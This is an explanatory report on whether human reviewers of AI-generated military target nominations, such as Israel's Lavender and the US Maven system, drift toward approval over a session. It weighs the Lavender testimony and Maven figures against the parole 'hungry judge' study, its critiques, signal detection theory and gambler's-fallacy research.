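# Order effects and decision fatigue in the review of machine-generated target nominations

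## What does a reviewer of machine target nominations do, and how fast?

Armed forces choose targets through a process that ends with a commander's decision to strike. It begins, sometimes months earlier, when someone notices a person, object or place that might be a lawful target. Software now finds many of these possible targets by searching satellite images, drone video, phone data and other intelligence. Each one it puts forward is a *nomination*, which a human *reviewer* then approves or rejects.

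A reviewer decides whether each nomination is *valid*, meaning that it meets the legal and operational criteria for a target, or *invalid*. Software can produce nominations faster than people can examine them, so a reviewer may decide on dozens in a row. If the reviewer's judgment changes along the way, the decision on a nomination depends partly on when it came up. An *order effect* is any change in a decision caused by the case's place in the sequence or by the cases before it.

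No military appears to have published a log of reviewers' decisions. The public knows about the work mostly from official descriptions of the procedure, a few officers who talked to journalists, and the reporting behind one recent book on the American system.

### From nomination to strike

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has published an unusually full description of its procedure. Before a strike, according to the IDF (2024), an intelligence analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander must decide whether to attack. Two software tools help the analyst. Habsora ("the gospel") merges data from many sources and points the analyst to physical objects that may have a military use. Lavender is a database that cross-references intelligence about people. The IDF's rules forbid analysts from identifying a target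 based on either tool alone, and the IDF denies that Lavender is a list of people it may attack.

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes what the user sees. A computer-vision model (software that recognises objects in images) finds a possible target in live satellite or drone video and draws a yellow box around it. The user checks the label, selects the target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike and watches the result, all on one screen. The same work used to require eight or nine separate systems.

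On-screen review is part of a longer process. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) lists the steps that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps practised while it developed Maven: find potential targets, identify them, locate them, filter them down to the lawful ones, rank them, assign them to firing units, and fire. A request to strike goes up the chain of command for approval. *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (OODA Loop, 2024) describes a very short version of this process in a 2020 exercise. Software scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target, soldiers agreed, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

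The number of people in the chain is a choice. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, watched an unclassified demonstration at the 18th Airborne Corps. In GZERO World's *AI Goes to War* (2026), she described a decision cycle with people at six points. The unit used AI to remove people from three of them. At one of the remaining three, people only supervised and could step in, which left two points where a person had to decide.

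Whoever reviews a nomination has up to four things to check, and each falls at a different place in the chain.

| Check | What the reviewer must establish | Where it mainly falls |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The person belongs to an armed group or takes a direct part in hostilities; the object is what the label claims | Analyst, then the authorising intelligence officer |
| Location | The person or object is at the given coordinates | Analyst, and again before firing if the target can move |
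| Current use | The building or object contributes to military action now, not only last month | Analyst and authorising officer, with a fresh look before an old target is struck |
| Expected civilian harm | The harm to civilians would not be excessive against the military advantage | Commander, with legal and other advisers |

A reviewer may be able to tell at a glance whether the yellow box contains a truck, but judging whether a house still serves a military purpose takes several sources and some knowledge of the place. Not every nomination gets all the checks in full. In a published exchange under an article on Israel's procedures, Cox, a former military lawyer, wrote that a formal estimate of civilian harm is obligatory only for deliberate, planned strikes, and that lawyers do not see every file. He also wrote that he had taken part in thousands of such reviews, and that his objections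 had several times averted a strike that would have caused civilian casualties. This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that a reviewer with time and training can catch errors that the earlier steps missed.

### Twenty seconds: the Lavender testimony

On 3 April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister publication Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used Lavender in a very different way. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) draws on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and worked with such tools. They said the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, and that the software marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army did not require officers to find out why the software had picked someone or to look at the raw intelligence, although it knew that the software made what it regarded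 as errors in about 10 percent of cases.

In Common Dreams' account of the investigation, an officer identified only as B. said they spent 20 seconds on each target "at this stage" and did dozens a day. The check consisted of making sure that the target was a man, which B. could tell from a voice. A separate look at expected civilian harm came afterwards. UPI (2024) carried the same words and quoted another officer who described constant pressure from superiors to bring more targets.

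At 20 seconds each, three dozen nominations take twelve minutes. Unless B. left out a large part of the work, B. did not spend a whole shift reviewing nominations. We do not know whether B. reviewed them in one sitting or a few at a time, which matters a great deal for any claim about tiredness.

B. also said that the officers at first checked that the machine had not made a mistake, but later relied on it and checked only the sex of the target. This is the closest the testimony comes to describing a drift toward approval, but the change seems to have happened over a longer period than one sitting, and it has more than one possible cause. The officers may have grown used to the output. Their superiors had also given sweeping permission to adopt the lists, and officers who are allowed to skip a check may skip it even when they are not tired.

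Checking that the voice is male can miss a phone that has changed hands. Lavender found suspects partly through their phones, and B. mentioned a man who had given his phone to his son. If the reviewer hears the son's male voice, the nomination passes and the wrong person is on the list. Being more rested or alert would not help the reviewer, because nothing in the 20-second check reveals the error.

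The 10 percent misidentification rate comes from the army's own test, reported second-hand and without a published sample size. According to Ynet, an Israeli news site, the intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and found 90 percent accuracy. The rate also depends on what counts as a militant. +972 Magazine's follow-up, *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, puts it at about 10 percent even by the army's own lax criteria; stricter criteria would presumably give a higher figure. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, treats the rate as the magazine's claim and not as an established fact.

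None of the officers gave a name in public, and *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* (Meyer, 2024) notes that Fortune could not verify their accounts. The Guardian published the same material, but +972 had shared the accounts with it, so both publications rely on the same witnesses. However, the accounts are more credible because they come from six people with first-hand experience, and what they said about pace went against their own interest.

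In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF wrote that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives and that Lavender is simply a database. It said that analysts must examine each target independently and that its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and civilian harm for each one. According to UPI, IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani added that an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve every target.

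These statements describe what the rules require, whereas the officers described what they did. *Expedient or Reckless?*, in which the war crimes researcher Elliott compares the two accounts, finds them partly compatible for that reason and points out that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure. Elliott also cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who say that the tools are used at a very preliminary stage and that legal advisers and more senior officers then examine the recommendations. Mimran claims that these reviewers sometimes send a recommendation back. Cox, the former military lawyer, replied to Elliott that scholars should treat unnamed sources with extreme caution.

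The 20-second figure is credible as one officer's description of one step in the first weeks of the war. It is not an average for the army, and it does not cover the commander's decision or the estimate of civilian harm. Neither side has published the share of nominations that reviewers rejected, which is the number that would help most.

### "Accept, accept, accept": Maven and the strikes on Iran

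The testimony about Maven is thinner. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays Manson's story of an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but later came round. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little idea why the software had flagged them.

This reporter's account of one soldier shows that approval had become his *usual answer*, the decision a reviewer gives most often or with least effort, and that he had little material to support any other decision. It does not report how fast he worked, how many nominations he reviewed or how often he was wrong. Nor does it show that he accepted anything he should have rejected. If nearly all the nominations were valid, a careful reviewer would also have clicked "accept" most of the time.

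Much larger numbers circulate about Maven, and people easily mix them up. Manson told GZERO Media that the system could *process* about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet, took the same figures from an extract of her book and wrote of American forces *hitting* up to 5,000 targets a day. CSIS cites an anonymous official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies Maven's imagery models, for the fivefold gain, and calls it an increase in targeting speed.

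The strike counts from the war in Iran suggest that "processing" is the safer word:

- In the first 24 hours the United States struck about 1,000 targets. Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, records Manson's caution that this need not be due to AI.
- CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a video of 11 March 2026 in which Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, gave a total of 5,500.
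- By late March the figure had reached 7,800, as Manson said in Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*.
- On the war's 32nd day the US administration's count stood at 11,000, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. Manson put it above 12,000 in the conversation that Hendrix published on 9 April.

American forces carried out 11,000 strikes in Iran in 32 days, an average of roughly 340 a day, and even the opening day's total was only a fifth of the 5,000. The 5,000 therefore cannot be a count of daily strikes. It may be the system's daily capacity, or a count of detections that somebody looked at and mostly set aside.

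Nobody has published the number of nominations approved, which is the figure that matters for a reviewer and falls between targets processed and targets struck. Probasco reports an Army goal of 1,000 decisions in one hour, which counts targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. If the 20 people in the targeting cell she describes shared those decisions equally, each would make 50 an hour, or one every 72 seconds. This is only an illustration, because the goal refers to firing units and does not specify how many people would share the work.

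The pace of strikes is also a poor guide to the pace of review because some targets come from a list that staff drew up long before. Others are *dynamic*, meaning that they move or that nobody had chosen them in advance. Bateman and Manson make this distinction for Iran without giving the proportions. Ynet's *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran* reports that hundreds of intelligence staff prepared Israel's own list for Iran, in teams that combined analysts from several units. A thousand strikes on the opening day may therefore rest on unhurried reviews from weeks earlier. Elliott reports a similar pace for the opening of the air campaign in Gaza, 3,600 targets in 100 hours, or 36 an hour, but concedes that the Israeli army had probably validated some of them beforehand.

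The US military's position is that commanders decide. In a statement on 11 March that opens the CSET report, Cooper wrote that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and added that AI tools can turn hours or days of work into seconds. Manson expects the military to defend that position strongly, but she worries in GZERO World that the underlying steps move so fast that the operator may lose sight of what a recommendation is based on. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 went further, warning that human approval may not be enough for control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

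Both positions can be true. A commander who decides on a list still depends on the people who built it by clicking "accept", and they are the ones who make decisions in long runs.

### Ten decisions in a row

Suppose a reviewer works through a *batch* of ten nominations in one *session*, a run of decisions between two breaks. Six nominations are valid (V) and four are invalid (I). This invalid share is far higher than the 10 percent the officers reported, but it lets the patterns fit into a short row. A stands for approve, R stands for reject, and errors are in bold.

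| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True status | V | V | I | I | V | V | V | I | I | V |
| No error | A | A | R | R | A | A | A | R | R | A |
| Drift toward approval | **R** | A | R | R | A | A | A | **A** | **A** | A |
| Reaction to the preceding case | A | A | R | **A** | **R** | A | A | R | **A** | **R** |
| Fatigue | A | A | R | R | A | A | **R** | **A** | R | A |

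*Drift toward approval* means that the approval rate rises over the sequence by more than the quality of the cases explains. The reviewer in that row starts out strict, even rejecting a valid nomination, but approves everything after the fourth. Rejections fall from three in the first half to none in the second, although each half contains two invalid nominations.

A reviewer who *reacts to the preceding case* may show no trend. The row has the correct number of rejections, two in each half, but this reviewer never rejects twice in a row. After rejecting one nomination, they let the next through, then reject a valid one as if to make up for it. Only comparing neighbouring decisions reveals this pattern. Reviewers may also react in other ways. A middling nomination may look weak after a very strong one, or a reviewer may carry the impression of one case over into the next, which would produce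 longer runs of the same answer rather than shorter ones.

In the *fatigue* row, the reviewer makes no mistakes until the seventh nomination and then errs in both directions. The number of approvals is still right, so approval rates alone would not reveal the errors. But a tired reviewer may also fall back on whatever takes least effort, and if that is approval, the row will look just like drift. A break could help tell them apart, because tiredness should ease with rest, whereas a reviewer who has come to trust the machine will presumably trust it just as much afterward.

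Ten decisions prove nothing, of course, since chance alone could produce any of these rows.

### Sensitivity, criterion and prevalence

When a reviewer approves more nominations, they may have become worse at telling invalid nominations from valid ones, or they may be demanding more evidence before rejecting one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study radar operators and radiologists, separates these two explanations. It treats the reviewer as someone looking for a signal. In target review, the signal is an *invalid* nomination, which should stop the process.

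Each nomination leaves the reviewer with some impression of how much is wrong with it. Invalid ones leave a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the reviewer rejects whenever the impression passes a certain threshold. Let H be the share of invalid nominations that the reviewer rejects and F the share of valid ones that the reviewer rejects. The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. Then

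d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

*Sensitivity*, d′, measures how well the reviewer tells the two kinds of nomination apart. A d′ of zero means the reviewer can't distinguish them at all. The *criterion*, c, measures how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before rejecting a nomination, so a higher criterion means more approvals. The formulas assume that the reviewer's impressions of both kinds follow normal curves with the same spread, which is only roughly true of real reviewers.

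In a hypothetical set of 1,000 nominations, 100 are invalid. A reviewer begins the day by rejecting 84 percent of the invalid nominations (H = 0.84) and 16 percent of the valid ones (F = 0.16), so d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = 0. Later the same reviewer rejects only half of the invalid nominations and about 2.3 percent of the valid ones. Since z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.023) ≈ −2, d′ is still 2, but c has risen to 1. The last row shows another possible afternoon, when sensitivity (d′) halves and the criterion (c) does not change.

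| | H | F | d′ | c | Approved, of 1,000 | Invalid among the approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2 | 0 | 773 | 16 |
| Higher criterion | 0.50 | 0.023 | 2 | 1 | 930 | 50 |
| Lower sensitivity | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1 | 0 | 653 | 31 |

With the higher criterion, approvals rise from 77 to 93 percent and three times as many invalid nominations get through, although the reviewer can still tell valid nominations from invalid ones as well as before. With lower sensitivity, approvals fall to 65 percent, but nearly twice as many invalid nominations get through as at the start. The approval rate alone is therefore a poor warning that more invalid nominations are getting through. The remedies also differ, since rest or better information might restore sensitivity, while a criterion may respond to instructions, pressure for more targets, or the consequences of a mistake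 for the reviewer.

Computing H and F requires knowing which nominations were invalid, and a record of approvals and rejections does not include that information. The remaining quantity is *prevalence*, the share of cases in the queue that have the problem the reviewer is looking for. Based on the Lavender testimony, it would be about 10 percent. An officer who decides on three dozen nominations a day would then see three or four invalid ones, too few for anyone, including the officer, to tell whether the share caught that day was 80 percent or 50 percent.

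## Did parole judges grant less as each session wore on?

The best-known evidence that people decide differently later in a session comes from parole boards in Israel, which decide whether prisoners may leave prison before their sentences end. Like reviewers of target nominations, the judges on these boards decide one case after another with a few minutes for each, and the order of the cases can be reconstructed from the files. The judges granted far fewer requests just before a break than just after one, and the researchers who noticed this suggested mental tiredness as the reason. Critics have since explained part of the pattern without tiredness, and newer records from the same setting show a smaller drop.

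### The 2011 study

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges had 22.5 years of experience on average and sat on two boards that together handled about 40 percent of Israel's parole requests. Nearly four in five cases were requests for parole. In the rest, prisoners or parolees asked for different terms, such as the removal of a tracking device. A criminologist and a social worker advised each judge, who decided about 23 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each.

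A late-morning snack break and a lunch break split the day into three sessions, and the judge chose when to take them. The first break came after about eight cases on average, but sometimes after only two and once after 28.

At the start of a session, the judges ruled for the prisoner about 65 percent of the time. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65 percent after the break. Each of the eight judges granted requests more often at the beginning of sessions than at the end. Overall, they turned down 64.2 percent of requests. Nearly half of these denials only postponed the decision, usually by about a month, but the researchers counted them because the prisoner stayed in prison.

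The fall to zero describes the longest sessions better than the typical one. Few sessions reached the highest positions, so the last points on the published graph are based on few cases. The graph covers the first 95 percent of the cases in each session. With only the first 80 percent, the drop is about 45 percentage points instead of 65, according to the researchers' supplement.

Cases at the start of a session were still more likely to succeed after the researchers tested whether weaker cases had simply come later. They used a logistic regression, a model that estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, to account for differences between judges, the seriousness of the crime, months served, previous imprisonments, the prisoner's sex and ethnicity, and whether a rehabilitation programme was available. The crimes in the first three cases were slightly more serious than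 those in the last three, which should have made the early rulings harsher.

In the model, the more requests a judge had already granted that day, the more likely the next prisoner was to succeed. The reverse would be expected if judges had a daily quota of favourable rulings and became strict once they had filled it.

According to Danziger and colleagues, the order of cases depended almost entirely on when each prisoner's attorney arrived. The attorneys waited where they could not follow the proceedings, and the judge learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared. Nobody involved seems to have noticed the pattern. The researchers showed 16 board members three descriptions of how rulings might relate to case order. None chose the correct one, and 15 thought that order made no difference.

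The researchers' proposed explanation was depletion, the idea that making decisions uses up mental resources that rest or food can restore. A related term, *decision fatigue*, means the claimed shift to less effortful decisions after making many. For a parole judge, denial was the easier decision. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, and the written verdicts averaged 90 and 47 words respectively.

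The researchers called this explanation speculation. They had no direct measure of the judges' mental resources or mood, and could not separate the effect of eating from the effect of resting. The popular name for the finding, the "hungry judge effect", therefore implies more than they claimed. The number of cases decided predicted the rulings better than the minutes elapsed did. This hints that deciding mattered more than the passage of time, but only weakly, because the two rose together closely.

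Tiredness does not explain one detail of their results well. In the main model, which adjusts for the growing count of decisions, the first case after lunch had about 18 times the odds of success of cases from the fourth onward in that session. By the third case, the advantage was no longer detectable. If tiredness were the cause, the benefit of a lunch break of nearly an hour would have to wear off within two cases, or about a quarter of an hour. The pattern is less abrupt in the two earlier sessions.

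### Was the order of cases random?

The first published objection, by Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), came a few months later in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*. They examined the original data, added 227 decisions from 12 more hearing days, and interviewed three attorneys, a parole judge and court staff. They concluded that the order of cases was not random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before it took a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in each session.

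Weinshall-Margel and Shapard found that prisoners without a lawyer made up about a third of the cases and succeeded 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for those with a lawyer. A board that hears prisoners without a lawyer last will grant less at the end of a session even if the judge is no more tired than at the start. The two researchers also suspected that attorneys with several clients presented their best cases first.

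But this can't account for the whole drop. Even if every prisoner at the start of a session had a lawyer and every prisoner at the end had none, the success rate would fall only from 35 to 15 percent, a drop of 20 points, while the published drop was 65. Attorneys who put their best cases first would make the drop larger, though nobody measured by how much.

In *Reply to Weinshall-Margel and Shapard*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) stood by their conclusion. They denied that cases were ordered by prison of origin and said that attorneys with several clients were too rare to affect the result. They added legal representation to their model and found that case order and the meal break still predicted the rulings.

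Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, points out gaps in the reply. The researchers had data on the prison of origin for only five of the 50 days. They also did not report how large the order effect remained after they controlled for lawyers, and it could have been much smaller even if it did not disappear.

### How a judge who never tires can produce the same drop

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, asked what the records would look like if the judge made no errors and never got tired. He simulated such a judge on a computer, using the averages that Danziger and colleagues had reported:

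1. The program generates 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36 percent deserve a favourable ruling.
2. It gives each case a length. Favourable rulings take longer on average, as in the real data.
3. The judge has 60 minutes per session and hears cases until the next one would run past the limit.
4. That case waits and becomes the first of the next session.

When 15 minutes remain in a session, there is time for almost any case. With five minutes left, only 12 percent of the favourable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46 percent of the unfavourable ones. Of every 100 cases that might come next, 36 are favourable and 64 are unfavourable, so about 4 favourable and 29 unfavourable cases would fit. The share of favourable rulings among the cases the judge still hears therefore falls from 36 percent to about 13 percent, even though the judge decides every case correctly.

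A smaller example shows the whole mechanism. Suppose that a grant always takes 8 minutes and a denial 5, that a third of the cases deserve a grant, and that a session lasts 20 minutes. The judge can tell in advance how long the next case will take. Over 81 sessions that each open with a randomly drawn case, the expected result is:

| Position in the session | Sessions that get this far | Grants | Share granted |
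|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 27 | 33% |
| 2 | 81 | 27 | 33% |
| 3 | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 0% |

Every session has time for two cases, so the first two rows show no drop. After one grant and one denial, seven minutes remain, so the judge can hear another denial but must put off a grant. A fourth case comes up only after three denials, when the five minutes left are again enough only for a denial. A grant that is put off opens the next session, so about half of later sessions begin with a grant, compared with a third of cases overall. The rate therefore also seems to recover after the break.

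In Glöckner's main simulation, the rate of favourable rulings started at about 45 percent and fell toward zero. This reproduces a large part of the published drop, but the simulation assumes that the judge knows roughly how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues maintain that judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. Glöckner replies that judges might be able to make a rough guess from the thickness of the file, the kind of request or the presence of a lawyer.

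He also simulated a judge without foresight, who keeps starting cases until the time limit has passed. With complete data, the drop disappeared. It came back, at about 15 points, when he cut the last 5 percent of cases from each session, as the original researchers had done for their graph, and made each ruling slightly resemble the one before. The case that runs past the limit tends to be long, and long cases are more often grants, so cutting the ends of sessions removes more grants than denials.

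Glöckner estimates that time management explains 15 to 45 percentage points of the published 65-point drop, depending on how much the judges could foresee. He concedes that it does not easily explain why judges granted parole so often in the first cases of the morning, since a judge is unlikely to carry a case over from the previous day. The order of prisoners with and without lawyers may explain some of the remaining 20 to 50 points, and so may a real effect of making many decisions.

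If tiredness explained the whole 65-point fall, its effect would be very large. Glöckner converts the fall into a difference of nearly two standard deviations, whereas a joint test of depletion by 23 laboratories found an effect close to zero. The psychologist Daniel Lakens, quoted by Chatziathanasiou, compares the effect to the difference in height between Dutch men and women, and argues that if hunger affected people that strongly, society would have organised itself around it. These comparisons are a good reason to doubt that tiredness caused the whole fall, but they do not rule out a smaller effect.

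Selection of this kind could also occur in target review, but in the opposite direction. Rejecting a nomination may take longer than approving it, because the reviewer has to look for more sources or write down a reason. A reviewer who leaves difficult nominations until after the break would then end each session with quick approvals, and the approval rate would rise during the session for reasons unrelated to tiredness.

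### New records from the same setting

The original data are confidential, so Glöckner could not test his explanation on them. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, collected new data from Israeli parole hearings in 2005, 2006 and 2008. They mainly wanted to know whether early release makes prisoners more or less likely to return to prison, but they first had to establish that case order affected the rulings. Theirs is a discussion paper, which economists circulate before final publication. Two of its four authors also wrote the 2011 study, so it is a useful second look but not an independent one.

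Meier and colleagues analysed 804 rulings on new parole requests. The share of prisoners who got parole fell from about 60 percent early in a session to about 30 percent late in it, roughly half the drop in the original study. With controls for the judge, the session, the day of the week, the prisoner and the presence of a lawyer, each later position lowered the chance of parole by 1.38 percentage points, or about 14 points over ten positions. They suggest their drop is smaller partly because they included the cases at the end of each session, which the original graph left out.

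Lawyers were again more common early in a session, and legal representation was the only one of the 12 characteristics the researchers checked that changed clearly with position. The first three prisoners were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than the rest, and a prisoner with a lawyer was 18 points more likely to get parole than a similar prisoner without one. Multiplied together, these figures imply that lawyers would raise the parole rate for the first three cases by only about 3 points relative to the rest. The order effect also appeared when the researchers looked at prisoners with and without lawyers separately. This answers much of the objection about lawyers, at least for these years.

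It is less clear how the order of cases was set. Officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service set it at random at the time, though late vans from the prisons sometimes changed it. The 2011 study attributed the order to when attorneys arrived, while its critics attributed it to which prison the prisoners came from and whether they had a lawyer. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and no one has published a record of how the lists were made.

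Meier and colleagues also tested Glöckner's explanation in several ways, with less decisive results:

- If judges put off long cases until after a break, cases should be longer at the start of a session. The researchers found no such trend, but their estimate is imprecise. If they measured length in minutes, as seems likely, it is compatible with cases becoming two and a half minutes shorter over ten positions, more than the average difference between a grant and a denial in the 2011 study.
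- The order effect shrank but remained sizeable when they left out the first three or the last three cases. Leaving out the last cases is not a neutral check, however, because Glöckner showed that cutting off the ends of sessions can produce a downward slope by itself.
- The effect stayed about the same when they allowed for the length of the previous case, and it also appeared when they measured minutes since the break instead of position.

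Together these checks make it unlikely that time management explains everything, but they do not show how much it contributes.

The 2011 results also do not show that the judges were tired. Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019), in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, note that the 2011 study never tested its explanation. They built a formal model of a judge who falls back on denial as mental resources run down, and compared it with the original data. According to Meier and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of this work, the main patterns held up, but one result did not fit the model. At any given position, a judge who had just granted parole was more likely to grant it again. If grants take more effort, that judge should be more depleted and therefore more likely to deny the next request. Meier and colleagues found the same pattern in their own data. They name hunger, bad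 mood and general fatigue as other possible causes and do not try to choose between them.

Judges on these boards probably did grant parole less often as a session went on, though the cause is unsettled. The estimated drop is about 14 points over ten cases, after adjusting for known differences between prisoners.

### Evidence from other courts

Evidence from other courts gives little support for a general rule that judges grant less as a session goes on. Meier and colleagues cite a 2019 study, by Plonsky and others, of asylum judges who decided up to five cases a day. Those judges were less likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants, the reverse of the parole pattern. Five cases may be too few to tire anyone, and the judges may have been comparing each applicant with the ones before, so the study doesn't directly contradict the parole finding, but it does show that a later place in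 the queue is not always a disadvantage.

Reviews of the subject often add studies of judges' general condition. None of the following measures time since a break, and two of them have run into trouble, as Chatziathanasiou recounts:

| What the researchers reported | What happened on re-examination |
|---|---|
| Judges imposed longer prison sentences just after the switch to summer time, when people lose sleep (Cho, Barnes and Guanara, 2017) | The legal scholar Holger Spamann found that the effect disappeared when he included cases that ended without a prison sentence |
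| US immigration judges made fewer favourable decisions on hot days, across 207,000 cases (Heyes and Saberian, 2019) | Spamann could not reproduce the result with a larger sample |
| Juvenile sentences were tougher after the local college football team lost unexpectedly (Eren and Mocan, 2018) | Chatziathanasiou mentions no specific re-examination |

The first two cases show that choosing which decisions to include when studying a reviewer's record can create or remove an effect, much as the ends of sessions did in the parole data.

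### The hungry judge as an argument for AI

By 2021 the parole study had more than 1,400 citations on Google Scholar, and Chatziathanasiou finds it especially popular in writing about AI in law. Writers there usually cite it in response to the worry that software which predicts a defendant's risk of reoffending may be biased. They argue that human judges are biased too, so much that hunger leads them to deny parole, and that almost any algorithm looks like an improvement by comparison.

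Chatziathanasiou argues that weak evidence about judges distorts the comparison between the risks of relying on people and of relying on software, which may bring new biases. He also argues that portraying courts as worse than they are damages public trust in them. He gives the example of the far-right German party AfD, which cited the study on Facebook to argue that judges should go on a diet so that they would sentence more harshly.

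Chatziathanasiou also concludes that, on the evidence he discusses, there is no hungry judge effect. That goes too far, because Glöckner's simulation leaves at least 20 points of the original drop unexplained, and the newer data, most of which Chatziathanasiou does not discuss, still show a decline. But his criticism of the argument for AI does not depend on this conclusion. Even a large order effect among judges would not show how often an algorithm is wrong, and there are simpler remedies to try first, such as the mandatory breaks that Meier and colleagues suggest.

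In target review, too, someone who believes that reviewers get worse over a session could argue either for removing the reviewer or for shortening sessions. The parole data are no better evidence for removing the reviewer than for shortening sessions.

### Why the drift ran toward denial

The parole judges denied requests more often as each session wore on, and denial was their usual answer. In a queue of mostly valid nominations, the usual answer is approval, so tired reviewers might approve more, but this is an extrapolation from the parole finding.

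The parole data alone cannot support that step, because denial was the more frequent ruling, took less time, and left everything as it was. Tired judges might have favored denial for any of these reasons, and the result would have looked the same. In target review, approval may be the more frequent and quicker answer, but rejection leaves things as they are, since no strike follows. Fatigue would therefore push reviewers toward approval if tired people choose what is frequent or quick, but toward rejection if they avoid changing the status quo.

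Danziger and colleagues excluded some cases that are closer to the work of approving nominations than the ones they analysed, because they did not regard them as real decisions. In these cases, about five on an average day, the prosecutor and the defence attorney had already agreed on the outcome and the judge only had to give final approval. The judges approved every one, whatever its place in the session.

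## Do people avoid repeating their recent decisions?

In the Israeli parole data, a judge who had just granted parole was more likely to grant the next request. This may be because similar prisoners came up one after another. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) studied three kinds of work where they could rule out most of this effect of case order. US asylum judges, Indian loan officers and baseball umpires were instead slightly less likely to repeat their previous decision than the cases warranted, a tendency called *negative autocorrelation*.

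### Judges, loan officers and umpires

Asylum judges decide whether someone who fears persecution at home may stay in the United States. The data cover 150,357 decisions by 357 judges between 1985 and 2013. Each court assigns its cases to judges at random, and the judges take them in order of arrival, so they can't choose their next case. A hearing typically lasts several hours, and the average judge decides about two asylum cases a day. Judges grant 29 percent of requests.

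Across all these cases, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a grant than after a denial, a gap barely distinguishable from chance. But many judges grant or deny almost everyone from certain countries, which leaves little room for the previous case to matter. Among judges who granted asylum to between 20 and 80 percent of that type of applicant, the gap was 1.1 points. It rose to 1.6 points when both cases fell on the same day, and to 3.3 when both applicants had also reached the court in the same way, either by applying themselves or after the authorities had caught them. The 3.3-point figure covers only a sixth of the decisions.

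The estimates control for how many of the judge's last five decisions were grants. They therefore compare judges who made the same number of recent grants but differ in whether their latest decision was a grant. They do not measure the total effect of one more grant.

The loan officers took part in an experiment by the economists Cole, Kanz and Klapper, who recruited 188 of them from Indian banks to judge real loan applications that the banks had already processed. Each session consisted of six files in random order, which gave 9,168 decisions in all. No applicant's loan depended on the answers, but the officers' pay did, under one of three schemes assigned at random:

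- **Flat:** 20 rupees for every approval, whether the loan was good or bad, and nothing for a rejection.
- **Stronger:** 20 rupees for approving a good loan, nothing for approving a bad one, and 10 for a rejection.
- **Strongest:** 50 rupees for approving a good loan, a loss of 100 for approving a bad one, and nothing for a rejection.

With flat pay, officers were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan if they had approved the one before. The other two pay schemes had no detectable effect of this kind. Among moderate officers, who approved between 30 and 70 percent of loans in their other sessions, the gap was 23 points with flat pay and about 5 points under the other schemes. The experimenters knew which loans had turned out well, so Chen and colleagues could check whether the officers were just responding to worse applications. Controlling for the loan's true quality reduced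 the gap only from 8 points to 7.

Most sessions in the experiment contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so a loan was less likely to be good if the previous one had been good. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2015), in slides on an earlier version of the study, put the difference at 13 to 20 percentage points. An officer who had noticed this pattern would have been right to alternate. However, the officers had been told that the files came at random from a large pool, and those with the most to gain from spotting the pattern alternated less, so it is unlikely that they had noticed it.

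Baseball umpires provide the largest sample and the clearest right answers. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls it a *strike* if it crossed a zone over home plate and a *ball* otherwise. A tracking system recorded each pitch's location to within a square centimetre. Across about 1.5 million calls, 127 umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call the same pitch a strike if their previous call had been a strike. The gap was 1.5 percentage points when the two calls came on consecutive pitches.

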